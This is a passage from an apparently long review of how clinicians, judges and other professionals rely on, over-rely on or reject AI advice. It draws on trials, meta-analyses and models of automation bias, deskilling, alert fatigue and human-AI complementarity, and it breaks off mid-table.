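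Physicians' diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed group received erroneous advice in only three of its six cases, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the adjusted drop on the affected ones would be about 28 points.

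The course clearly did not make the physicians immune. It may still have helped them, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the results don't show how physicians would have done on the same cases alone.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. In 140 of them, an AI listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the AI also produced diagnoses, but the doctor did not see them.

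When doctors could see the AI's main suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The 29 matches cannot all be attributed to automation bias, because hard cases can lead a doctor and an AI to the same wrong answer independently. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 3 points lower to 37 points higher, so the study is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal.

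Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they saw the AI's suggestions and 62.3% when they did not, after adjustment. In an exploratory analysis, the gain was largest on the hardest cases, but on the easiest quarter doctors did 7.7 percentage points worse with the AI. A doctor who would have recognised a simple case alone has little to gain from suggestions and may be misled by them. The comparison somewhat favours the AI because doctors could not look anything up in either condition. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot.

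### When errors bring no correction

A doctor who accepts a wrong output without noticing will remember it as another case in which the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in a share e of cases and the doctor notices a share c of those errors, the accuracy the doctor perceives is

1 − ec

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time. A doctor who catches 80% of its errors will think the AI is right 92% of the time. If the doctor checks less and catches only 20%, the AI will seem right 98% of the time. The AI looks better because the doctor is checking less, and the apparent improvement is a reason to check even less.

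Over-reliance can also develop across many hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that, in an analysis of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it very difficult to judge how the model performed overall.

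Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors and final-year medical students would notice an AI malfunctioning. The 48 participants (18 students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians) each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten sounds, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. In the last block, the visual display also came from a different recording than the sound, a further sign of malfunction.

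Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The rest classified the sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. The second arrangement is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think through a case before they receive advice.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. In the first block, the participants failed the first standard because the AI was right 90% of the time. In the other three, they met it by doing better than the failing AI, but they failed the second standard because they did worse than people did before seeing the AI's answers.

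Participants had just seen ten wrong answers in a row, yet only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said yes.

Deciding first did not help. In the last block, participants who classified the sound before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is not strong evidence that deciding first does harm, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it.

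The participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who decided first, confidence in their initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. This difference in timing is only suggestive, because confidence after seeing the AI's answer and trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount over the whole experiment (0.35 and 0.37 points), and trust ratings varied more between people, which makes a decline harder to detect.

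The doctors' self-doubt was reasonable given the accuracy figure they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree about whether a sound is normal, the odds that the AI is right are 0.96 × 0.20 to 0.04 × 0.80, or six to one, so the doctor should defer to the AI on any single sound. The rate of disagreement was better evidence that the AI was unreliable. This doctor would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two sounds in ten, but with an AI that is always wrong on about eight. A doctor who considers each case separately can easily miss that pattern, but software could detect it by counting the disagreements.

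Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect an AI malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients. They also argue that these organisations should share accountability and that AI systems should give doctors better cues, such as a measure of uncertainty.

The experiment has important limits. More than a third of the participants were students and almost half reported no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. Participants had only a heart sound and a few details about the patient, and could not examine anyone. The AI's accuracy fell faster and further than in most real malfunctions. It also always fell in the same order, and there was no comparison group whose AI stayed reliable. Fatigue could therefore have contributed to the results, although the stable accuracy of participants'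 first answers counts against this. The mismatched display in the last block could also have had an effect.

Prompt feedback was not enough to break the cycle in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and won or lost ten points. The AI was wrong in 11 of 21 cases. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or 50%, even though they rated their trust in wrong recommendations an average of 0.77 points lower than in correct ones. Measuring trust alone would not have shown how often participants accepted wrong recommendations despite this lower trust.

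Participants did use some judgement. They accepted 83.5% of the correct recommendations and made the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with the 48% they would have got right by accepting every recommendation. Nurses made up most of the sample, and the task did not test whether they could diagnose the cases themselves. Some may have accepted a doubtful recommendation because they had no better answer. The recruitment company's panel relied on people's own statements that they were nurses or physicians. The study also counted 50 unanswered cases as rejections. Excluding those cases, participants accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations.

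### Losing the skill to check

An expert who relies on an AI for months or years may become less able to work without it, and so less able to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible adenomas on the screen during the examination.

In a study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. As Sánchez describes it, they looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, comparing the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after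 adjustment for other factors.

A weakness of the study is that it was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and the two periods it compared fell in different parts of the year. Patients who had a colonoscopy without the software after it became available may have differed from earlier patients in ways that the adjustment did not capture. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced the software would have helped to rule out a general decline.

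Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and searched less actively when it was off. A habit like that might disappear after a few days of unassisted work, sooner than lost skill would return. Three months of data cannot show which happened. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* by van Zyl (2026) calls the study the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can lower unaided performance, which is a stronger claim than the study's design supports.

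Sánchez searched four medical databases in August 2026 and found no second study confirming the result. One person selected the studies for that review, so it may have missed some. Evidence from outside medicine is indirect. Van Zyl cites an experiment in which people who had used a language model to write essays did much worse when they had to write without it, and a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. The essay writers were not experts losing an established skill, and the survey cannot show whether AI use weakened people's thinking or weaker thinkers used AI more.

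Any judgement about the Polish result must also take account of the software's benefits. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. A centre that always uses the software could therefore find more adenomas than before, even if its doctors became somewhat worse at finding them unaided. The lost skill would put patients at risk when the software was out of service or did not highlight a growth.

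Van Zyl suggests that skills fade partly because experts form fewer hypotheses of their own and partly because they begin to doubt their intuition when it conflicts with the machine. The heart-sound experiment offers some support for the second idea, since participants lost confidence within a single session without becoming less accurate. Trainees may never acquire the skill at all, a problem Bainbridge foresaw. The Polish study could not have detected this, since all its doctors had learned to find adenomas before the software arrived. To find out, researchers would need to compare doctors who trained with and without AI, testing both groups with the software switched off.

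## Why experts reject correct advice

The same experts can trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected or left unanswered about one in six of the correct ones. They also rated their trust about half a point lower on the seven-point scale when they found a case difficult. They may have needed help most in those cases, although a case that is hard for a nurse may also be hard for the AI.

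When an expert rejects correct advice, the result is a false negative if the advice was an alarm and a false positive if it was an all-clear. Experts have reasons for both kinds of rejection, and some are good.

### False alarms, misses and alert fatigue

In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) distinguished between compliance, which means acting when a warning system signals, and reliance, which means not acting when it is silent. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "over-reliance". A nurse complies with a monitor by going to the patient when it beeps, and relies on it by staying at the desk because it is quiet.

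False alarms should mainly weaken compliance (responding when an alert sounds), and misses should mainly weaken reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) tested this with participants who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for equipment faults with the help of an automatic alert. False alarms made them respond less readily to the alert. Misses made them watch the instruments themselves, which left less attention for their other tasks. A 2007 follow-up with McCarley found that misses reduced only reliance, as predicted, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more.

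Because clinicians learn about an AI's false alarms much sooner than its misses, they can stop trusting its alarms but still trust it when it raises none. The same person can therefore under-rely and over-rely on the same system.

Suppose a hospital alarm checks patients for signs of an emergency, and 40 of every 10,000 checks happen during a real one. The hospital can choose a sensitive or a strict setting.

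| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 95% and 90% | 75% and 99% |
| Emergencies flagged | 38 | 30 |
| False alarms | 996 | about 100 |
| Alarms that are real | 1 in 27 | 1 in 4 |
| Share of alarms nurses answer (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Emergencies that get a response | 19 | 27 |

If nurses cannot tell real alarms from false ones, the share of emergencies that get a response is the alarm's sensitivity multiplied by the share of alarms they answer. A setting that detects 95% of emergencies therefore helps more patients than one that detects 75% only if nurses answer its alarms at least 79% as often (75 divided by 95). A developer who reports only sensitivity leaves out how often nurses respond.

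Alert fatigue is the decline in people's responses to alerts as false or unimportant ones accumulate. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about prescriptions. Many of those overrides were probably right. By the threshold rule for referring patients, an alarm that is right one time in 27 is worth answering only if ignoring an emergency does more than about 26 times as much harm as a needless check. That is surely true of a cardiac arrest but may not be of a minor drug interaction. However, a clinician who has learned to dismiss alerts without reading them may dismiss the important ones too.

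### Algorithm aversion

People also abandon algorithms that plainly outperform them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their pay. One task was to forecast how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human, because they had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less easily than human ones.

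Later experiments found the opposite tendency, called algorithm appreciation. Lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had not seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference. Their preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

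Medical specialists can be just as reluctant to accept correct advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) reports a study in which 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions with AI support. In 1,384 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, but the doctor switched in only 139 of them (10%). In another 569 cases, the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the original answer in 487 (86%).

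Switching corrected 139 answers and spoiled 82, a net gain of 57, and raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point. If the doctors had adopted the AI's answer in all of these cases, the net gain would have been 815. Overconfidence may explain why they didn't switch more often. The study did not test whether the doctors would have listened more to a colleague, so it doesn't show an aversion to algorithms in particular. Experts may also reject correct advice because they know something the AI does not. In breast screening, arbitrators who overruled correct AI recalls sometimes had earlier mammograms that the AI lacked.

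### Bail judges who went back to old habits

American courts have a longer record of experts working with algorithmic advice. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home on a promise to return to court or must first deposit cash bail. Risk assessment tools estimate the chance that the person will miss a court date or commit a new offence. Most places that use these tools let judges disagree with the recommendations, and judges frequently ignore them, according to *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024).

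Kentucky made such a tool mandatory in 2011. In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

This drift does not prove that the judges were wrong. Stevenson's study also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so some judges may have been reacting to real failures. They also saw only one kind of error. A judge may read in the newspaper about a crime committed after release, but nobody finds out which detained people would have stayed out of trouble. These false positives tend to stay hidden in bail decisions, whereas in medicine the misses do. A judge who learns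 only from visible errors will tend to become harsher.

Judges may also care how a decision will look. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does less damage to a judge who can point to a recommendation afterwards. But *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that scores can also misrepresent risk in ways that damage the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

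### Are judges' overrides any good?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data came from a single US city (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*).

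The better judges seem to have used extra information well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that they were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct. The sample had only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people, too few to say much about what makes a good override.

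An earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offenses and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%. These estimates depend on assumptions about how jailed people would have behaved if released.

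The tools that courts use are simpler than that algorithm and only moderately accurate. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found areas under the curve of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, where 0.5 is chance. At that level of accuracy, the tools make many wrong recommendations that a good judge could catch.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of one of these tools, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses age and eight factors about criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of release or cash bail. Court staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case, the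 judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, which the PSA does not use.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in 2025, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts:

| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
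| PSA recommended bail, judge chose release | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended release, judge chose bail | 89 | 70 |

Judges without the printout agreed with the PSA by coincidence, so seeing it changed the outcome in perhaps one case in 18.

To find out whether those changes were improvements, the researchers needed to know whether the PSA reduced unnecessary bail decisions, which nobody can observe directly. Random assignment let them estimate the difference between the groups without knowing the total in either. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would commit no crime if released. If judges release 560 of the people who would commit no crime with the PSA and 540 without it, the PSA has prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever the unknown number is.

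Judges moved towards the PSA's recommendations, but the PSA made no statistically significant difference to their false positives, false negatives or overall error rate.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the cases where judges disagreed with it provided some of the missing evidence. When a judge released someone despite a recommendation of bail and that person committed no new crime, the recommendation was a false positive. When a judge imposed bail despite a recommendation of release, the researchers couldn't know what the person would have done if released, so they calculated a range of possible results.

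Even with that uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives (unnecessary bail decisions) than the judges did, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. For new crimes, the data show that the judges did better than the PSA if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better.

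This does not mean that judges generally predict crime better than the PSA, because the local formula sets how much risk the county tolerates. A more lenient formula would have produced fewer false positives from the same scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried the language model Llama 3 on the PSA's inputs, without the police account, and it too was harsher than the judges.

In Utah, the same tool was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, with 9,855 cases, in which judges worked only from paper files. When the PSA recommended release, judges who had not seen it imposed cash bail in 80% of cases, and judges who had seen it did so in 72%. Whether the PSA improved these decisions depends on how much harm one thinks bail does. The greater the harm, the more the data favour giving judges the PSA.

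Judges in Utah may have spotted a real difference in risk when they set cash bail for people whom the PSA recommended releasing. In cases where the judge did not see the PSA, 14.0% of these people were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom the PSA recommended releasing and the judge released. But bail can disrupt a person's work and family life and make later offending more likely, so Imai and colleagues warn against using such raw figures to measure good judgement.

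### Overrides that caught a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study whether experts could recognise bad advice. Staff on a child-welfare hotline there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and showed staff scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

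Staff changed their decisions once they had the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. According to the abstract of a related paper by the same researchers, listed by Talking Machines, decisions also became better aligned with the tool's assessments after its introduction. But staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

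Hotline staff and the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study may have performed differently because they faced different kinds of error. Hotline staff could look at the family's records and hear the caller's account, so a score based on faulty inputs could look obviously wrong. The judges were overriding an algorithm that was working as intended, and its remaining errors were probably harder to recognise. Experts may be much better at catching a malfunction than at improving on a sound prediction. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment struggled even with a malfunction, but they had far less information about each patient than hotline staff have about a family.

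### Overrides that depend on who is being judged

An expert's freedom to reject advice can also allow prejudice to affect decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and found that judges' departures from its advice were related to race, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Age, marital status and employment also predicted departures, but toward leniency. Some of these may be legitimate reasons for a lighter sentence, and the pattern alone cannot show why the judges departed from the advice.

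Experiments can isolate the effect of a person's background by changing nothing else. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group the person being judged belongs to. The second, with 904 participants, found this pattern. It was about as strong for advice from a human expert as for advice from an algorithm, so the problem lay in how people use advice of any kind.

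The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the officials might also differ from the earlier participants in training or experience. The evidence that officials adhere selectively is therefore weaker than the second experiment alone would suggest.

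*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) describes an experiment that tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The two groups followed the recommendations equally often, so human oversight did not prevent the first AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected those decisions.

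Professionals interviewed afterwards said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested they need guidance on when to override the AI. An employer who adds a human reviewer to correct a biased AI may therefore keep the AI's bias when the reviewer agrees with it and add the reviewer's own bias when they override it.

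## When human and AI together beat the AI alone, and how to divide the cases

An employer who adds a human reviewer to an AI usually hopes that the two will do better together than either would alone, a result researchers call complementarity. This is a stricter test than whether the AI helps people. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 85% and the doctor with the AI 80%, the AI has helped the doctor, but patients would have received more correct answers from the AI alone.

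### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

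The outcome depended heavily on which member was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
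| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Participants changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right on hotel reviews, and did the reverse on birds.

Human-AI pairs also did worse on decisions than on creative work. They scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above when writing or designing something, though that gain could be due to chance. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the 106 experiments gave them separate parts of the task.

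The baseline is a little harsh because it picks the better performer after the scores are in, which also rewards luck. Participants may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants received this feedback and with losses when they did not. This is only partly encouraging for clinics, where feedback about misses comes late or never.

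*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it does not prove that human-AI pairs have got worse.

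Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most experimenters never checked whether the person added anything. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this analysis was exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

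### Physicians with language models

Physicians who consult a language model tend to do better than those who don't. Feuerriegel, in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, reports a modest average gain of 0.20 across 15 studies with 498 physicians. This comparison doesn't show whether physicians using a model do better than the model alone.

In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores (the median was 76% with it and 74% without it). GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

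Training experts to use AI may improve their performance. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians who had learned to use a language model scored 27.5 points higher than colleagues with conventional resources, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two more trials with a similar outcome. In one, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, from 2026, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available studies and likewise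 found no consistent advantage for the pair.

Written cases favour the model, because somebody has already gathered the relevant facts and put them into words. Such a trial doesn't measure a physician's ability to notice, for example, that a patient is short of breath while talking. These results therefore show that physicians add little to a model's reading of a prepared case, but not that they add little to care.

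Part of the shortfall comes from physicians accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched only 64.3% of the time. Citations strongly influenced whether physicians switched. They gave up a wrong answer for correct advice only 34% of the time when the advice had no supporting citation, but they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 65% of the time when it had one.

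Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a counterexample, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. The people and models evidently had the knowledge needed to complement each other, but having a single physician decide how far to believe a model may not be a good way to use it.

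### How much weight the AI's opinion gets

In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had professional radiologists assess cases both with and without an AI's predictions. On some kinds of cases, the radiologists were more accurate when they did not see the prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, report how the radiologists weighed the two opinions, using a formula for odds. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, or 9. If the condition is as likely as not before anyone examines the case, the formula is

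final odds = (AI's odds)^b × (own odds)^c

When the two opinions rest on independent evidence, the weights b and c should both be 1, so that the odds multiply. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.87.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 30% and the AI puts it at 90%. Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9, which is a probability of 79%. Weighting the two estimates as radiologists actually do gives 46%. The radiologist would therefore judge the patient more likely healthy than ill, although the combined evidence clearly points to illness.

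### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds is a mistake if the two opinions share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of ill people and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, it rises to 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment. This is a strong case of complementarity, since neither flag alone could have justified treatment.

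Now suppose the AI and the doctor always react to the same shadow on the same image. The AI's agreement then adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will put the chance at 83%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues cite the radiologist experiment as some of the evidence that people do this.

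Their model shows the effect of this error as AI improves. A person and an AI each estimate some quantity, such as how severe a patient's illness is, from small clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each estimate is but wrongly treats the two as independent.

Suppose a doctor has ten clues about a patient, plus general knowledge of similar patients that is worth another ten clues. The table gives the average squared error of each estimate, scaled so that an estimate from general knowledge alone would have an error of 1. The ideal doctor correctly accounts for the overlap.

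| Clues the AI uses | Of these, known to the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, double-counting | Ideal doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.528 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.422 | 0.412 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.327 |

When the AI has five clues, most of which the doctor already has, it makes an ordinary doctor worse. With ten clues and less overlap, the doctor and AI together do better than either alone, even though the doctor counts some evidence twice. With 20 clues, the AI alone does better than the ordinary doctor using it. The ideal doctor improves on the AI's result in all three cases, though sometimes only slightly.

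Amin and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally. Even a weak AI helps a person who already has less than half of its evidence, but if the overlap is more than half, a weak AI does harm until it passes a certain level of ability. Above a still higher overlap, 75% in this example, the assisted person is never the best choice. Whatever the overlap, once the AI passes a certain level of ability, a person who double-counts only makes its answer worse. At the 40% overlap in the table's last two rows, the AI reaches that level at about 17 clues.

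When the AI's estimate uses 20 clues, the ideal doctor gives the AI's opinion about 12% less weight than the double-counting doctor does, but gives their own opinion about 70% less, because the AI's estimate already includes eight of the doctor's ten clues. Few experts would find that easy, and the radiologists in the 2023 experiment did the opposite, keeping most of the weight on their own reading.

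Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice, but they assume that people never learn to use AI better and that the overlap stays the same as AI improves. Overlap is low when the person has evidence the AI cannot get, such as the police accounts available to judges in the Dane County trial. A hospital could also lower it by training an AI on what its doctors tend to miss. A screen that separates new evidence from what the doctor already knows might also help the doctor avoid counting the same evidence twice.

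### Which cases to automate

If people combine evidence this badly, an organisation may do better to decide in advance who handles which cases. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues show how to do this without a theory of how people think.

The method needs an AI that gives a calibrated probability x that the answer is "yes". Calibrated means, for example, that the answer is "yes" in 70% of the cases given 70%. Someone who follows the AI will say "yes" when x is above one half and "no" when it is below, and will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of x and 1 − x.

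V(x) is the share of cases that people get right when they see x and then make the decision themselves. The organisation should automate a case when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise give it to a person. Someone who used the AI's probability perfectly would never fall below max(x, 1 − x), because they could always copy the AI. If V(x) is lower, people are making the AI's answers worse.

To measure V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 online participants in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and 65.4% were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied the probabilities. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

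| Probability shown that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The crossing points were at 33% and 69%. Participants raised accuracy considerably when the AI was uncertain and lowered it by almost as much when the AI was confident. These effects nearly cancelled out, so participants with the AI were right 73.5% of the time overall, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

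In September 2024, every new participant judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The researchers had used the first experiment to predict the accuracy of all five.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
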